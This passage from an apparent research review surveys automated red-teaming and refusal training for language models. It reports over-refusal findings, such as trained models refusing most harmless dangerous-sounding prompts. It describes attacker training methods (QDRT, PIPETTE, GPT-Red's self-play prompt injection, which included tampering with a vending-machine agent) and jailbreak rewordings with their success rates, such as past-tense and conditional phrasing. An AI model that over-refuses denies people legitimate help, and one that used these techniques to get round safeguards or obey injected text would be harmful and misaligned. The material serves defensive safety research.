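| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 69% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 71% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith succeeded on more tasks than RL-Hammer, but its attacks produced a weaker defender in three of the four comparisons, so a higher success rate does not guarantee better training data. PIPETTE's attacks produced the strongest defender every time. Each of the 40 tasks counts for 2.5 percentage points, so several of the smaller differences could be chance. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks and sampled them differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. But quantity alone probably doesn't explain the result, because PISmith's larger collections mostly produced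 weaker defenders than RL-Hammer's.

### Keeping the best attack of each kind

*Quality-diversity search* is a more direct approach. The developer defines a grid of topics and attack styles, and the program keeps the most successful attack in each cell. It compares a new attack only with others in the same cell, so a highly effective play about a forged letter can't replace a weaker, misspelt request to change a mark.

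Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, applied this idea to attack prompts. It takes prompts from the grid, changes them, and keeps the better versions. It does not train an attacker. Wang, Xue and colleagues do so in a method called QDRT, which uses 14 categories of harm and 11 attack styles, making 154 cells. Four attackers share the styles between them. At each step, an attacker receives a category $c$ and a style $s$, and its reward for a prompt $x$ is

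$$r(c,s,x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\bigl[\,p(c\mid x,y)\; p(s\mid x)\; r(x,y)\,\bigr]$$

Judge models estimate the first two factors, which are the probabilities that the attack belongs to that category and that style. Because the three factors are multiplied together, an attack in the wrong style gets little reward no matter how harmful the reply is.

The table gives the share of cells that contain an attack, then the sum of the unsafety scores of each cell's best attack. The maximum possible sum is 154.

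| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 11%, 7 | 12%, 2 | 13%, 3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40%, 32 | 66%, 53 | 46%, 60 |
| Attacker before reinforcement learning | 60%, 52 | 69%, 52 | 73%, 80 |
| Rewarded only for success | 58%, 64 | 58%, 64 | 68%, 81 |
| GFlowNets | 74%, 80 | 75%, 77 | 80%, 101 |
| QDRT | 96%, 102 | 98%, 94 | 98%, 130 |

The third and fourth rows show the trade-off. Rewarding only success raised the total score against all three defenders but reduced the number of filled cells, whereas QDRT raised both. QDRT's average score per filled cell (0.62 to 0.86) is similar to that of the attacker rewarded only for success (0.72 to 0.78), so most of the improvement comes from filling more cells.

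Naming the cell in the prompt increases coverage even without reinforcement learning. When the researchers fine-tuned the starting attacker on examples labelled with their category and style, it filled 75% to 83% of the grid instead of 60% to 73%. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose a similar method, giving the attacker several system prompts during training, but have not tried it.

The coverage figures count a cell as filled even if the defender's reply to the attack was harmless, so 98% coverage does not mean that 98% of the combinations work. QDRT also trained with the same grid and judges that the test uses. Rainbow Teaming fills a grid too, but the attackers trained with GFlowNets or rewarded only for success were not trained to fill one. When the researchers checked the judges by having a different model relabel the styles, QDRT's totals fell by 2% to 10%, but it stayed ahead. They have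 not tested whether it would also cover a grid with other categories.

### Training against many defenders

An attacker may also have to vary its attacks if it faces models with different weaknesses. OpenAI used this approach on a large scale in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started from GPT-5.5, the company's best model at the time. Training the attacker took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. The attacker deals mainly with prompt injection and has had less training on getting models to answer harmful requests.

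GPT-Red and its defenders learn together by *self-play*, in a loop.

1. The program picks a task, such as searching the web or using email, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plant text, usually the result of a single tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data.
3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, reads what happened, revises them and submits a final version.
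4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real outsider could not reach. These earn nothing.
5. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the defender does what the attack wanted, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

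As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards. In smaller test runs, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist its current strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another.

In preliminary experiments, however, attackers that faced a single improving defender often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. This agrees with Tava's finding that a learning defender only delays the narrowing, although Tava's defender received very little training in each round. Adding more defenders, especially ones that resist different types of attack, rewarded the attacker for finding each one's particular weakness. If one school assistant can be fooled only by plays and another only by fake messages from a teacher, an attacker that always writes plays gets no reward from the second.

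Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that worked on each defender on the other eight. Many failed, so the attacker had tailored its attacks to its opponents. This shows that the attacks varied across defenders, but the result would be the same if the attacker had only one strategy for each. Training against a pool of defenders also can't force variety if they all share a weakness, because a single attack that works on all of them earns the full reward.

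The researchers also compared defenders that had trained against three kinds of attacker. Two were frozen models that only followed a prompt, and one of these could test its attacks on the defender first. The third learned through self-play. Defenders trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and were the most robust to attacks held out from training. The variety of its attacks may have contributed, but the self-play attacker was also stronger and adapted to the defender, so the comparison doesn't separate these effects.

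OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time, and held back several kinds of test.

- **Attacks.** GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, and the researchers tested it on the stronger half.
- **Datasets.** They held out one dataset from each domain, such as web search.
- **Domains.** They held out the whole domain of agentic coding, in which a model works with files and software tools.

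GPT-5.6's robustness was above 50% on these tests, with a high of 89%. When GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for that competition. Against attacks in which planted text imitates the model's own reasoning, its robustness was 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for the older GPT-5.1.

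These are large improvements, and they extend to tasks that GPT-5.6 did not train on. But GPT-Red wrote both the training attacks and the held-out attacks, so those tests provide little evidence about tactics that GPT-Red doesn't use. People wrote the competition attacks, but they were attacking older models and could not adapt to GPT-5.6.

The diversity of GPT-Red's attacks is also hard to judge. Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity even among attacks in the same environment, but they base this on qualitative inspection and give no diversity score. GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human red-teamers in the competition scenarios, but the researchers note that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

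### Grids and environments as seed sets

QDRT started from prompts that filled at most 13% of its grid and ended with at least 96% filled, so the example prompts limited it very little. The grid limits it more, and is in effect a seed set made of categories instead of examples. Wang, Xue and colleagues took the harm categories from an existing guard model and adapted the styles from Rainbow Teaming, and the search can't add to either. If an attacker comes up with a twelfth style, the judge assigns it to one of the existing 11, where it has to compete with attacks of a different kind and the program may discard it. QDRT also tells its attackers to write a single one-line question, which rules out long prompts and attacks spread over several messages.

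GPT-Red's environments determine the task, the goal and the place where the attack goes, but the attacker chooses the tactic. Its skill also extends beyond those environments. After practising in a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals, including changing a price and cancelling another customer's order. The attacks it contributes to training still depend on the environments and goals that people chose. If nobody builds an environment for stolen exam papers, the training data will contain no attacks of that kind.

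PIPETTE's dictionary comes closest to avoiding a fixed list, because it grows as the attacker discovers new tactics. But reinforcement learning can reward only what the attacker writes. In Tava's set-up, the attacker writes 1,536 attacks between updates. A tactic that the starting model uses once in a thousand attempts has a 79% chance of appearing in that batch, while one it uses once in a million attempts has a 0.15% chance. Post-training makes a model's rare outputs even rarer, so the starting model also limits what the search can find. Mining real conversations could supply some of the missing tactics, because it doesn't depend on what the attacker is likely to write.

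## Do refusals carry over to wordings absent from training?

No training set contains every way of phrasing a harmful request, so refusal training works only if the model also refuses harmful requests worded in ways it has never seen. How far refusals carry over to new wordings depends on whether the model learned what makes a request harmful or only what the training requests look like.

Suppose a school trains its assistant to refuse commands to write a note from a parent. The assistant might learn what forgery is, or it might learn only to refuse commands that mention notes and parents. Either way, it will refuse another such command. If it has learned what forgery is, it will also refuse a pupil who asks indirectly how such a note might be worded, and it will help a mother write a real one. If it has learned only to react to the wording, it will help the pupil and refuse the mother. A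 model could also learn some of both.

The failure of refusals to carry over is usually called *mismatched generalization*, a name Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave it in *Jailbroken*. A model learns from far more varied text in pretraining than in safety training, so it can follow some requests that its safety training never covered. In their clearest example, they encoded a request as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read the code, but its safety training probably contained no encoded requests. They distinguish this from *competing objectives*, where a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

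Attacks based on these two ideas worked on all 32 requests that Wei and colleagues took from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. Both companies had used such requests to improve their safety training, so only the presentation was new. Encoded text is an extreme case, though, and later researchers tested whether ordinary rewording would also work.

### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each as a question about the past. In the school's case, a command to forge a note would become a question about how pupils used to word such notes. They tried 20 versions of each request and counted the request as a success if at least one reply was unsafe. They repeated the test with questions about the future. The table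 gives success rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase, because a single past-tense attempt already worked for 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The measured rate also depends on the judge, and GPT-4o's was 65% instead of 88% when Llama-3 70B was the judge. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before answering, often gave replies too general to help an attacker much.

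These models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest, but their interpretation is still open. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think past-tense requests were missing from the refusal data, but they also suggest that a model may treat a question about history as more benign than a plan for the future, which it often is. The rewriting also turned commands into questions, so tense was not the only change.

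The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the missing examples, using 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same stock refusal. They mixed different amounts of ordinary conversation into the training data to limit over-refusal, and tested the model on the other 50 requests.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
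|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The refusals carried over to 50 requests that were not in the new data, so the model did not need a past-tense example of every harmful request. This supports the idea that the original data contained too few such examples, or none. Part of the improvement came from the model refusing more requests of every kind. When refusals made up 2% of the new data, the model avoided most of this excess refusal but remained vulnerable to about a quarter of the harmful requests. The harmless test requests were all commands, so the last column doesn't show how often the model would refuse a pupil's real question about history.

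### Ordinary questions close to a known request

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, looked for weaknesses without choosing a particular grammatical form. They started from the same 100 requests. For each request, a model without safety training wrote harmful answers, and GPT-4o wrote about 1,000 questions that would lead to those answers. They did not instruct GPT-4o to disguise anything. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each request.

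| Model | Original requests that worked | Requests with at least one working related question | Unsafe replies per 1,000 related questions | Unsafe replies per 1,000 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% | 36 | 22 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 91% | 19 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 89% | 45 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 99% | 123 | 264 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 11% | 96% | 71 | 182 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 97% | 95 | 357 |

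GPT-4o replied safely to more than 96% of the related questions, but 89% of the requests had at least one related question that drew an unsafe reply. Someone could cite the first figure to argue that refusals generalize well, or the second to argue that they generalize badly. The share of requests falls from 89% to 68% when at least ten such questions are required, and to 8% when at least 100 are. The 89% figure is the relevant one for an attacker, who needs only one question that works.

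Plain paraphrases got an unsafe reply from GPT-4o about 2% of the time, while a single past-tense question worked for 57% of requests. The two studies used different judges and settings, but the gap is too big for that to be the likely explanation. GPT-4o seems to have refused most rewordings but failed badly on a few particular forms. A developer who tests a model on random paraphrases could easily miss such a form.

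The first three models in the table refused the original requests almost every time, even over 100 attempts. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on those requests. Paraphrases worked much less often on them than on the other three models. If the suspicion is right, training on a request protects well against close paraphrases but less well against less similar questions. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo also succeeded less often the closer the question was to the original request. However, the first three models are newer and may be safer for other reasons. The related questions also contain details from the harmful answers, so they differ from the originals in content as well as wording.

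In a talk on this work, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) concluded that safety training generalizes "partly, but not completely", which is a fair summary of both 2024 studies.

### Tests on newer models

*Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) separated tense from other features of grammar. They rewrote the same 100 JailbreakBench requests in seven forms, including statements, conditionals, and questions in the present, past and future. They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, sampled ten replies to each prompt, and counted an attack as successful if at least one reply was harmful. Commands also got ten tries, so the comparison is fairer than in the past-tense study.

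All 16 models did worst on requests phrased as conditionals. Compared with commands, conditionals increased attack success by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 points (Apertus 8B). Larger models were not reliably safer, and in three families the larger model had the bigger increase.

With one reply per request, Gemma-2 2B answered none of the 100 harmful commands, 11 of the present-tense questions, 17 of the past-tense questions and 24 of the conditionals. This suggests that tense was only part of the problem, since more than half of the past-tense effect in this model comes from asking a question instead of giving a command.

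The researchers then looked for the cause inside Gemma-2 2B and found a feature in its internal activity that responds to commands. When they strengthened this feature while the model read harmful requests in other forms, the model refused every request that it had previously answered. Strengthening randomly chosen features had this effect only 18% of the time. Weakening the command feature did much less, leading to harmful answers for 8% of the commands. Klerings and colleagues conclude that refusal in this model depends on a combination of signals, including harmfulness and grammatical form, which is a mixture of the two hypotheses.

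A model that stops refusing a request does not always give a harmful answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports the effect of replacing certain words in harmful requests that Qwen3.5 models had refused. Explicit refusals fell by 16 to 20 percentage points in the two smallest models and by 8 points in the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. But the share of the largest model's replies that a guard model classified as harmful rose by only 0.4 points. The largest model mostly gave other safe replies, so a test that only looks for refusal phrases would have overstated the loss of safety.

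There is less evidence about closed models. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, found that past-tense rewording still gets harmful pictures out of several recent image generators. For text, Cisco's *proprietary problems* gives the results of general attacks on 15 closed models, not of rewording in particular. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% of the time against GPT-5.4, but 64.91% of the time against the weakest model. In longer conversations, the rates rose to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% for GPT-5.4. The best closed models are evidently much harder to attack than the models of 2024, though a particular form of wording can often work even when the average success rate is low.

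### How refusals spread

Refusals spread to topics left out of the training data. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested this on LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. Their safety data covers privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on a random sample of 500 images from this data and another on 500 images with no privacy examples. Both copies also trained on 5,000 ordinary examples. The second copy still refused every unsafe privacy image in the test.

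This result seems to support the idea that the model learned what is harmful, but there are two other possible explanations. GPT-4 with vision wrote the instructions for all the categories using a single prompt, so the privacy examples in the test probably resembled the training examples in style. LLaVA's language model had also received safety training before it learned to handle images, so the 500 images may have restored its earlier refusals instead of teaching it a new idea of harm.

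Refusals spread much less from text to pictures. Zong and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaVA on a text-only safety dataset. It then refused all the harmful requests in a text benchmark, up from about 94%. But it still answered 85% of the harmful instructions about harmless pictures (87% before), and it failed to refuse 57% of the unsafe pictures (73% before). Training on the picture data reduced both rates to below 1%. In this case, a text-only dataset would have left a large gap even if it had covered every topic.

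Training carries over more easily to a new language than to a new tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite two studies in which training in English carried over to other languages, one of them on refusals in particular. They suggest that a model represents a sentence and its translation in much the same way but must represent the past and present tenses differently, since tense affects meaning. If so, the size of a change in wording depends on how the model represents the text, and a developer can't judge it by reading the prompts.

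Refusals can also spread to harmless requests that share words with harmful ones. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) describes a test with 150 disguised harmful prompts and 150 harmless prompts that use the same sensitive words for purposes such as education or defensive programming. A reasoning model trained with standard reinforcement learning refused 98.67% of the harmful prompts and 94.67% of the harmless ones. The paper presents this as direct evidence that the model relied on the words. But a model that refused nearly everything would have the same refusal rates, so the test also needs harmless prompts without those words.

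Harmless requests can also show how unstable the refusal boundary is. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) introduces a set of 10,000 prompts, grouped into close paraphrases with the same intent, and finds that models sometimes accept one phrasing and refuse another. An overall refusal rate does not show these contradictions. For example, a model that refuses half of mothers' requests for help with a letter might refuse those that say "note" and accept those that say "letter".

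### Knowledge that the model does not use

A rival explanation for the failures on reworded requests is that the model recognises the harm but still does not refuse. Klerings and colleagues found some evidence for this. They built a simple classifier that compares a model's internal representation of a request with its average representations of harmful and harmless commands. The classifier was right about 70% of the time on commands and about as often on other grammatical forms, even where attack success was much higher. The signal of harm therefore survived the change in grammar, but it was fairly weak, since guessing would be right 50% of the time.

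In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) use repeated sampling to support this explanation. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 harmful requests with direct refusals and 30,000 helpful examples, then tested it with attacks absent from the training data. Past-tense requests worked 50% of the time, and requests wrapped in persuasive arguments worked 92%. When the researchers sampled 64 replies to each request and scored only the best, the rates fell to 20% and 32%. They conclude that the model has the knowledge it needs, but that refusal training does not reliably bring it out.

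That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A model that refuses a request only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 tries, so a slight tendency to refuse would be enough to produce this result.

Their theoretical argument uses a standard bound from research on moving a model to new kinds of data:

$$\epsilon_{\text{test}} \le \epsilon_{\text{train}} + d(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda$$

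Here $\epsilon_{\text{test}}$ is the failure rate on unfamiliar attacks, $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the failure rate on requests like those in training, and $\lambda$ is the error that no amount of training removes. The distance $d$ measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of request. After refusal training, familiar harmful requests were clearly separate from helpful instructions in the model's representations, but unfamiliar attacks were mixed in with the helpful instructions. A large $d$ allows a high failure rate but doesn't guarantee one, so this result is consistent with the failures without proving what caused them.

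### Training on reasons

If the knowledge is there, teaching the model to use it should help more than showing it more refusals. Wang, Qin and colleagues tested this with a method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. They gave GPT-4o each harmful request with guidelines for reasoning in steps, reflecting on its progress, scoring each step's safety, and basing its final reply on those scores. They used other models to filter out responses that didn't follow the guidelines or failed to refuse. They then trained Llama on the requests and full responses but left out the guidelines, so that it would learn to reason this way unprompted.

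The table gives attack success rates for the 8-billion-parameter model, with one reply per attack. The smaller training set had 800 harmful requests and 2,500 helpful examples.

| Attack | Direct refusals, 800 | Direct refusals, 5,000 | Reasoning, 800 | Reasoning, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Jailbreak prompts from the web | 31.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 4.0% |
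| Requests framed as a cipher | 50.0% | 58.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Past tense | 66.0% | 50.0% | 19.0% | 17.0% |
| Persuasive arguments | 84.0% | 92.0% | 72.0% | 44.0% |

More training examples of the same kind did not reliably protect the model against unfamiliar attacks. When the model was trained to refuse directly, using over six times as many harmful requests made it more vulnerable to three of the four kinds of unfamiliar attack. This may be partly because refusals made up a smaller proportion of the larger training set (14% instead of 24%).

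Both methods used the same harmful requests, so the improvement from reasoning must come from the responses. A narrow set of requests therefore does not by itself determine how far refusals spread. The researchers measured helpfulness with tests of coding, mathematics and tool use, which would not show whether the model had also begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Some attacks worked more often after training on reasoning than after other defences. Wang, Qin and colleagues also applied their reasoning method to a version of Llama 3 that had already been through safety training, and compared it with two methods that act directly on a model's internal representations. Past-tense attacks worked on 6% of attempts after training on reasoning and on 2% after either of the other methods. Persuasive arguments worked on 26% of attempts after training on reasoning, and on 4% and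 2% after the other two.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-1*, used only 1,000 examples but chose them from a much broader pool. They collected 529,816 harmful requests, variously written by humans, generated by models or built from templates, from 18 sources. Removing near-duplicates left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then answered each request, citing a written policy for the relevant kind of harm. GPT-4o scored the answers, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three criteria. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing an example from the most crowded combinations of source and harm category.

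They fine-tuned several models on the result, with and without the reasoning. The table gives the share of safe replies on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests.

| Model | Before | With reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | 50.0% | 87.6% | 66.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning model) | 53.2% | 92.8% | 82.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 57.2% | 88.8% | 94.8% |
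| Llama-8B-Instruct | 73.2% | 87.2% | 99.6% |

Reasoning helped the models that already reason before answering, but the two ordinary chatbots did better without it. This counts against the view that direct refusals teach only a superficial pattern. Unlike the base models in the previous experiment, the chatbots had already been through safety training, so short answers may have been enough to strengthen what they had learned. The broader range of requests could also have helped. Or the chatbots may have begun to refuse more requests of every kind.

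Training on STAR-1 made two reasoning models over-refuse. They answered only 68.9% of a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions. Adding as many as 915 harmless variants of the training requests raised this to 78.1% but lowered the average safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%.

On WildJailbreak, training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples also gave better results than training on SafeChain's 40,000 safety examples with reasoning (87.6% against 69.2% for the Qwen reasoning model). STAR-1's examples also had stricter filtering and more detailed reasoning, so this doesn't show that variety matters more than quantity. A version of STAR-1 with lower-scoring answers reached only 74.0%. WildJailbreak is the paper's most useful test for this question. Another of its tests, JailbreakBench, shares some sources with STAR-1, so a good score there may partly reflect familiar requests.

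Other work also suggests that the content of the replies matters. *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) describes a method that inserts a structured safety analysis between a model's reasoning and its answer. The method produced fewer harmful replies than STAR-1 in most comparisons, with little over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that replacing one stock refusal with 15 different phrasings made models answer more harmless requests, but training only on the reasons for refusing worked better.

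### Why a failure does not prove that the data was narrow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their refusal data, so outsiders can't check whether a wording that gets past a model's refusals was missing from that data. A model might have trained on many refusals of past-tense requests and learned little from them. It might classify the reworded request as less harmful, or its training to be helpful might outweigh its safety training, a conflict Wei and colleagues call competing objectives.

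Later training can also remove some of a model's refusals. Zong and colleagues found that the language model inside LLaVA answered 9.5% of a set of unsafe text questions before it was trained to handle images and 26.5% afterwards. Removing training examples that a guard model flagged as harmful lowered the second figure only to 22.5%. Someone who tested LLaVA but not the original language model might blame gaps in the safety data for failures that later training caused.

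Success on a published attack is just as hard to interpret, because developers can add the attack to their training data, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion did with 394 examples. A current model that refuses past-tense requests may have learned a broader idea of harm, or it may have been trained on past-tense requests. Telling these apart requires testing the model on a wording that the developer has never seen.

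Open training data makes the link easier to examine. Klerings and colleagues analysed the post-training data of three open models and found far more commands than questions, which matches the weakness they had measured. Adding more varied sentence forms reduced the worst attack success rate from 85% to 8%. This result is much stronger evidence of the link than any test of a finished model, because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect.

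## Does more varied data make a safer model?

Klerings and colleagues varied sentence forms, while other experiments have varied the attacks, the unsafe replies, the difficulty of the prompts, or the models that wrote the data. More variety usually produced a safer model, but in most of these experiments something besides variety also changed.

### Expanding a few known attacks

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of a small seed set. They assume no defence stops every attack, so a developer should watch for new jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to answer harmful requests) and block each kind after seeing a few examples. Their benchmark has six attack strategies, including encoded requests, harmful requests nested inside another task, and long conversations that drift towards a forbidden topic. The defence that worked best has three steps.

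1. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reads an attack that succeeded, summarises its strategy, and writes a new attack that applies the strategy to a different harmful goal. It makes 1,000 attempts per strategy.
2. The researchers add an equal number of harmless user requests.
3. They fine-tune a guard model on the mixture. The guard checks each prompt before it reaches the assistant.

Each strategy has only one observed attack, so the 5,000 to 6,000 training attacks come from at most six seeds. The generated attacks keep the seed's tactic and vary the topic, which is the reverse of the process for Kimi K2. If the school's seed were a play in which a character reads a forged letter aloud, the generated attacks would be plays about changed marks or stolen exam papers.

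The researchers tested the guard in front of three assistants, GPT-4o and two small open models, and measured the share of attacks that drew a harmful reply. With one observed attack per strategy as a seed, the guard cut this rate by 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% for unfamiliar variants. The rates generally fell further as the number of seeds rose, up to 25 per strategy.

The "unfamiliar" variants are only altered versions of the same six strategies, with a different code or added misspellings, for example. The experiment therefore shows that a few seeds can cover the tactics they contain, but it doesn't test tactics that no seed contains.

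Peng and colleagues also varied the number of generated attacks while keeping one seed per strategy. When the guard trained only on copies of the seeds, 12% of attacks succeeded, averaged over both kinds of test. With 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, about 1.3% succeeded. The researchers repeated the smaller datasets until they were as large as the biggest one, so extra training can't explain the improvement. It must come from the different examples, though these differed in both topic and wording.

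The choice of generator mattered less. Going from a generator with 8 billion parameters to one with 405 billion lowered the guard's attack success rate by about 40%, though not steadily. Many of the generated attacks did not work as intended. In one, what should have been a request for a weapon became one for a household warning device.

Other defences gained less from the same data. One used a language model to write text-matching patterns for the observed attacks. After one example per strategy, it blocked most new attacks of the same kind, but it did much worse than the guard on the altered versions. Extra generated attacks roughly halved the success rate of attacks against it, compared with a ninefold reduction for the guard. Another defence, which appends a safety reminder to the user's prompt, hardly benefited from the extra attacks. How far protection spreads depends on the learning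 method as well as the data.

The guard refused very few extra harmless requests, but this was an easy test. The harmless requests in both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably helped. They did not test harmless requests that look like attacks. The approach also depends on somebody noticing the first successful attack. By then, it may be too late if a single harmful answer can do serious damage.

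### More tactics, or just more examples?

*TRIDENT* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the attack tactic and kept the harmful instructions the same. The researchers made three training sets for Llama-3.1-8B: one disguised every instruction as a question about the past, one nested each inside another task, and one used a range of tactics. The model trained on the range of tactics was the safest. It also resisted some tactics outside its training data, which the paper attributes to similarities between tactics. Since the instructions were the same, a wider choice of topics can't explain the result. However, the comparison doesn't rule out that the attacks in the varied set were also better written than those in the other two.

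A varied dataset can be small. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) teaches a model to draft an answer and check whether it is safe before replying. The full training set has 80,000 examples, but training on a sample of 500 was enough to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct strongly resistant to attacks. The full set contains attacks made by several methods, so the sample was probably still fairly varied.

Removing three of the attack methods did more harm, even though 63,000 examples remained. The resulting model resisted attacks less well than the one trained on the full set. The kinds of attack in the data seem to matter more than the number of examples, at least beyond the first few hundred. But the paper's tests include attacks made by two of the removed methods, so the model trained on the full set may have done better partly because it had already seen attacks made by those methods.

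### Varying the unsafe replies

Some safety training uses examples of bad replies as well as good ones. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, kept the harmful prompts fixed and looked for more varied bad replies. Safety training usually makes unsafe replies rare, not impossible, so finding them takes many attempts. Ordinary sampling wastes most of these on near-identical refusals. The researchers' method, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), drops repetitive replies before the model has finished writing them. To get 64 replies, it generates 1,024 openings of 64 tokens each, keeps 256, extends those by another 64 tokens, keeps 64, and lets the model complete them. At each selection it looks for a set $A$ of $n$ partial replies that maximises

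$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s \in A} q(s) + \lambda\, \bar{d}(A)$$

Here $q(s)$ measures how probable the text is under the model, which helps exclude nonsense, and $\bar{d}(A)$ is the average distance between the replies' embeddings. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much diversity counts. The selection keeps unsafe replies because they differ in meaning from refusals, although nothing in the formula rewards harm.

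Hajra and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to steer a model away from the unsafe replies and towards refusals. They compared PDPS with ordinary sampling and with diverse beam search, an older method that encourages variety in individual token choices. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 64 replies was unsafe. Before the extra training, 75% of attacks succeeded, and the last column of the table gives the rate afterwards.

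| Source of the unsafe replies | Prompts with at least one unsafe reply | Distance between unsafe replies | Attack success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse beam search | 61% | 0.24 | 41% |
| Ordinary sampling | 70% | 0.31 | 36% |
| PDPS | 96% | 0.47 | 24% |

The second column is an average over four models and four test sets, and the third is for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench. The success rates look high because an attacker gets 64 attempts. If every prompt carried the same risk, a success rate of 75% would mean that about 2.1% of individual replies were unsafe, and a rate of 24% would mean about 0.4% were.

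Hajra and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider range of failures in the training data. But PDPS also finds unsafe replies to more prompts, so the model probably trained on more prompts as well as more varied replies. The two middle columns rank the methods in the same order, so they can't show which difference caused the improvement. A fairer test would use the same prompts and the same number of unsafe replies for each method.

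The paper also doesn't name the model or the test prompts for this experiment, so the test may have reused prompts from training. It doesn't report over-refusal, which could account for part of the improvement.

Unsafe replies can also train a classifier to detect them. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, generated such replies by changing a model's internal activity as it wrote. They took 128 pairs of examples, one showing an unwanted behaviour and one not, and used them to estimate a direction $v$ in the model's activations that corresponds to the behaviour. In the simplest version, $v$ is the average difference between the two halves of the pairs. While the model writes, the program changes each activation $h$ to

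$$h + \gamma v$$

where $\gamma$ is the steering strength. The prompts came from the full training data, so only the unwanted behaviour depended on the small set of examples.

The researchers replaced the violating examples in four datasets with steered replies from OLMo-2-7B, an open model. They trained a detector on each modified dataset and tested it on real violations. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random violation above a random acceptable reply (0.5 for guessing).

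| Behaviour to detect | Original examples | Replies from prompting | Best steered replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (false statements) | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
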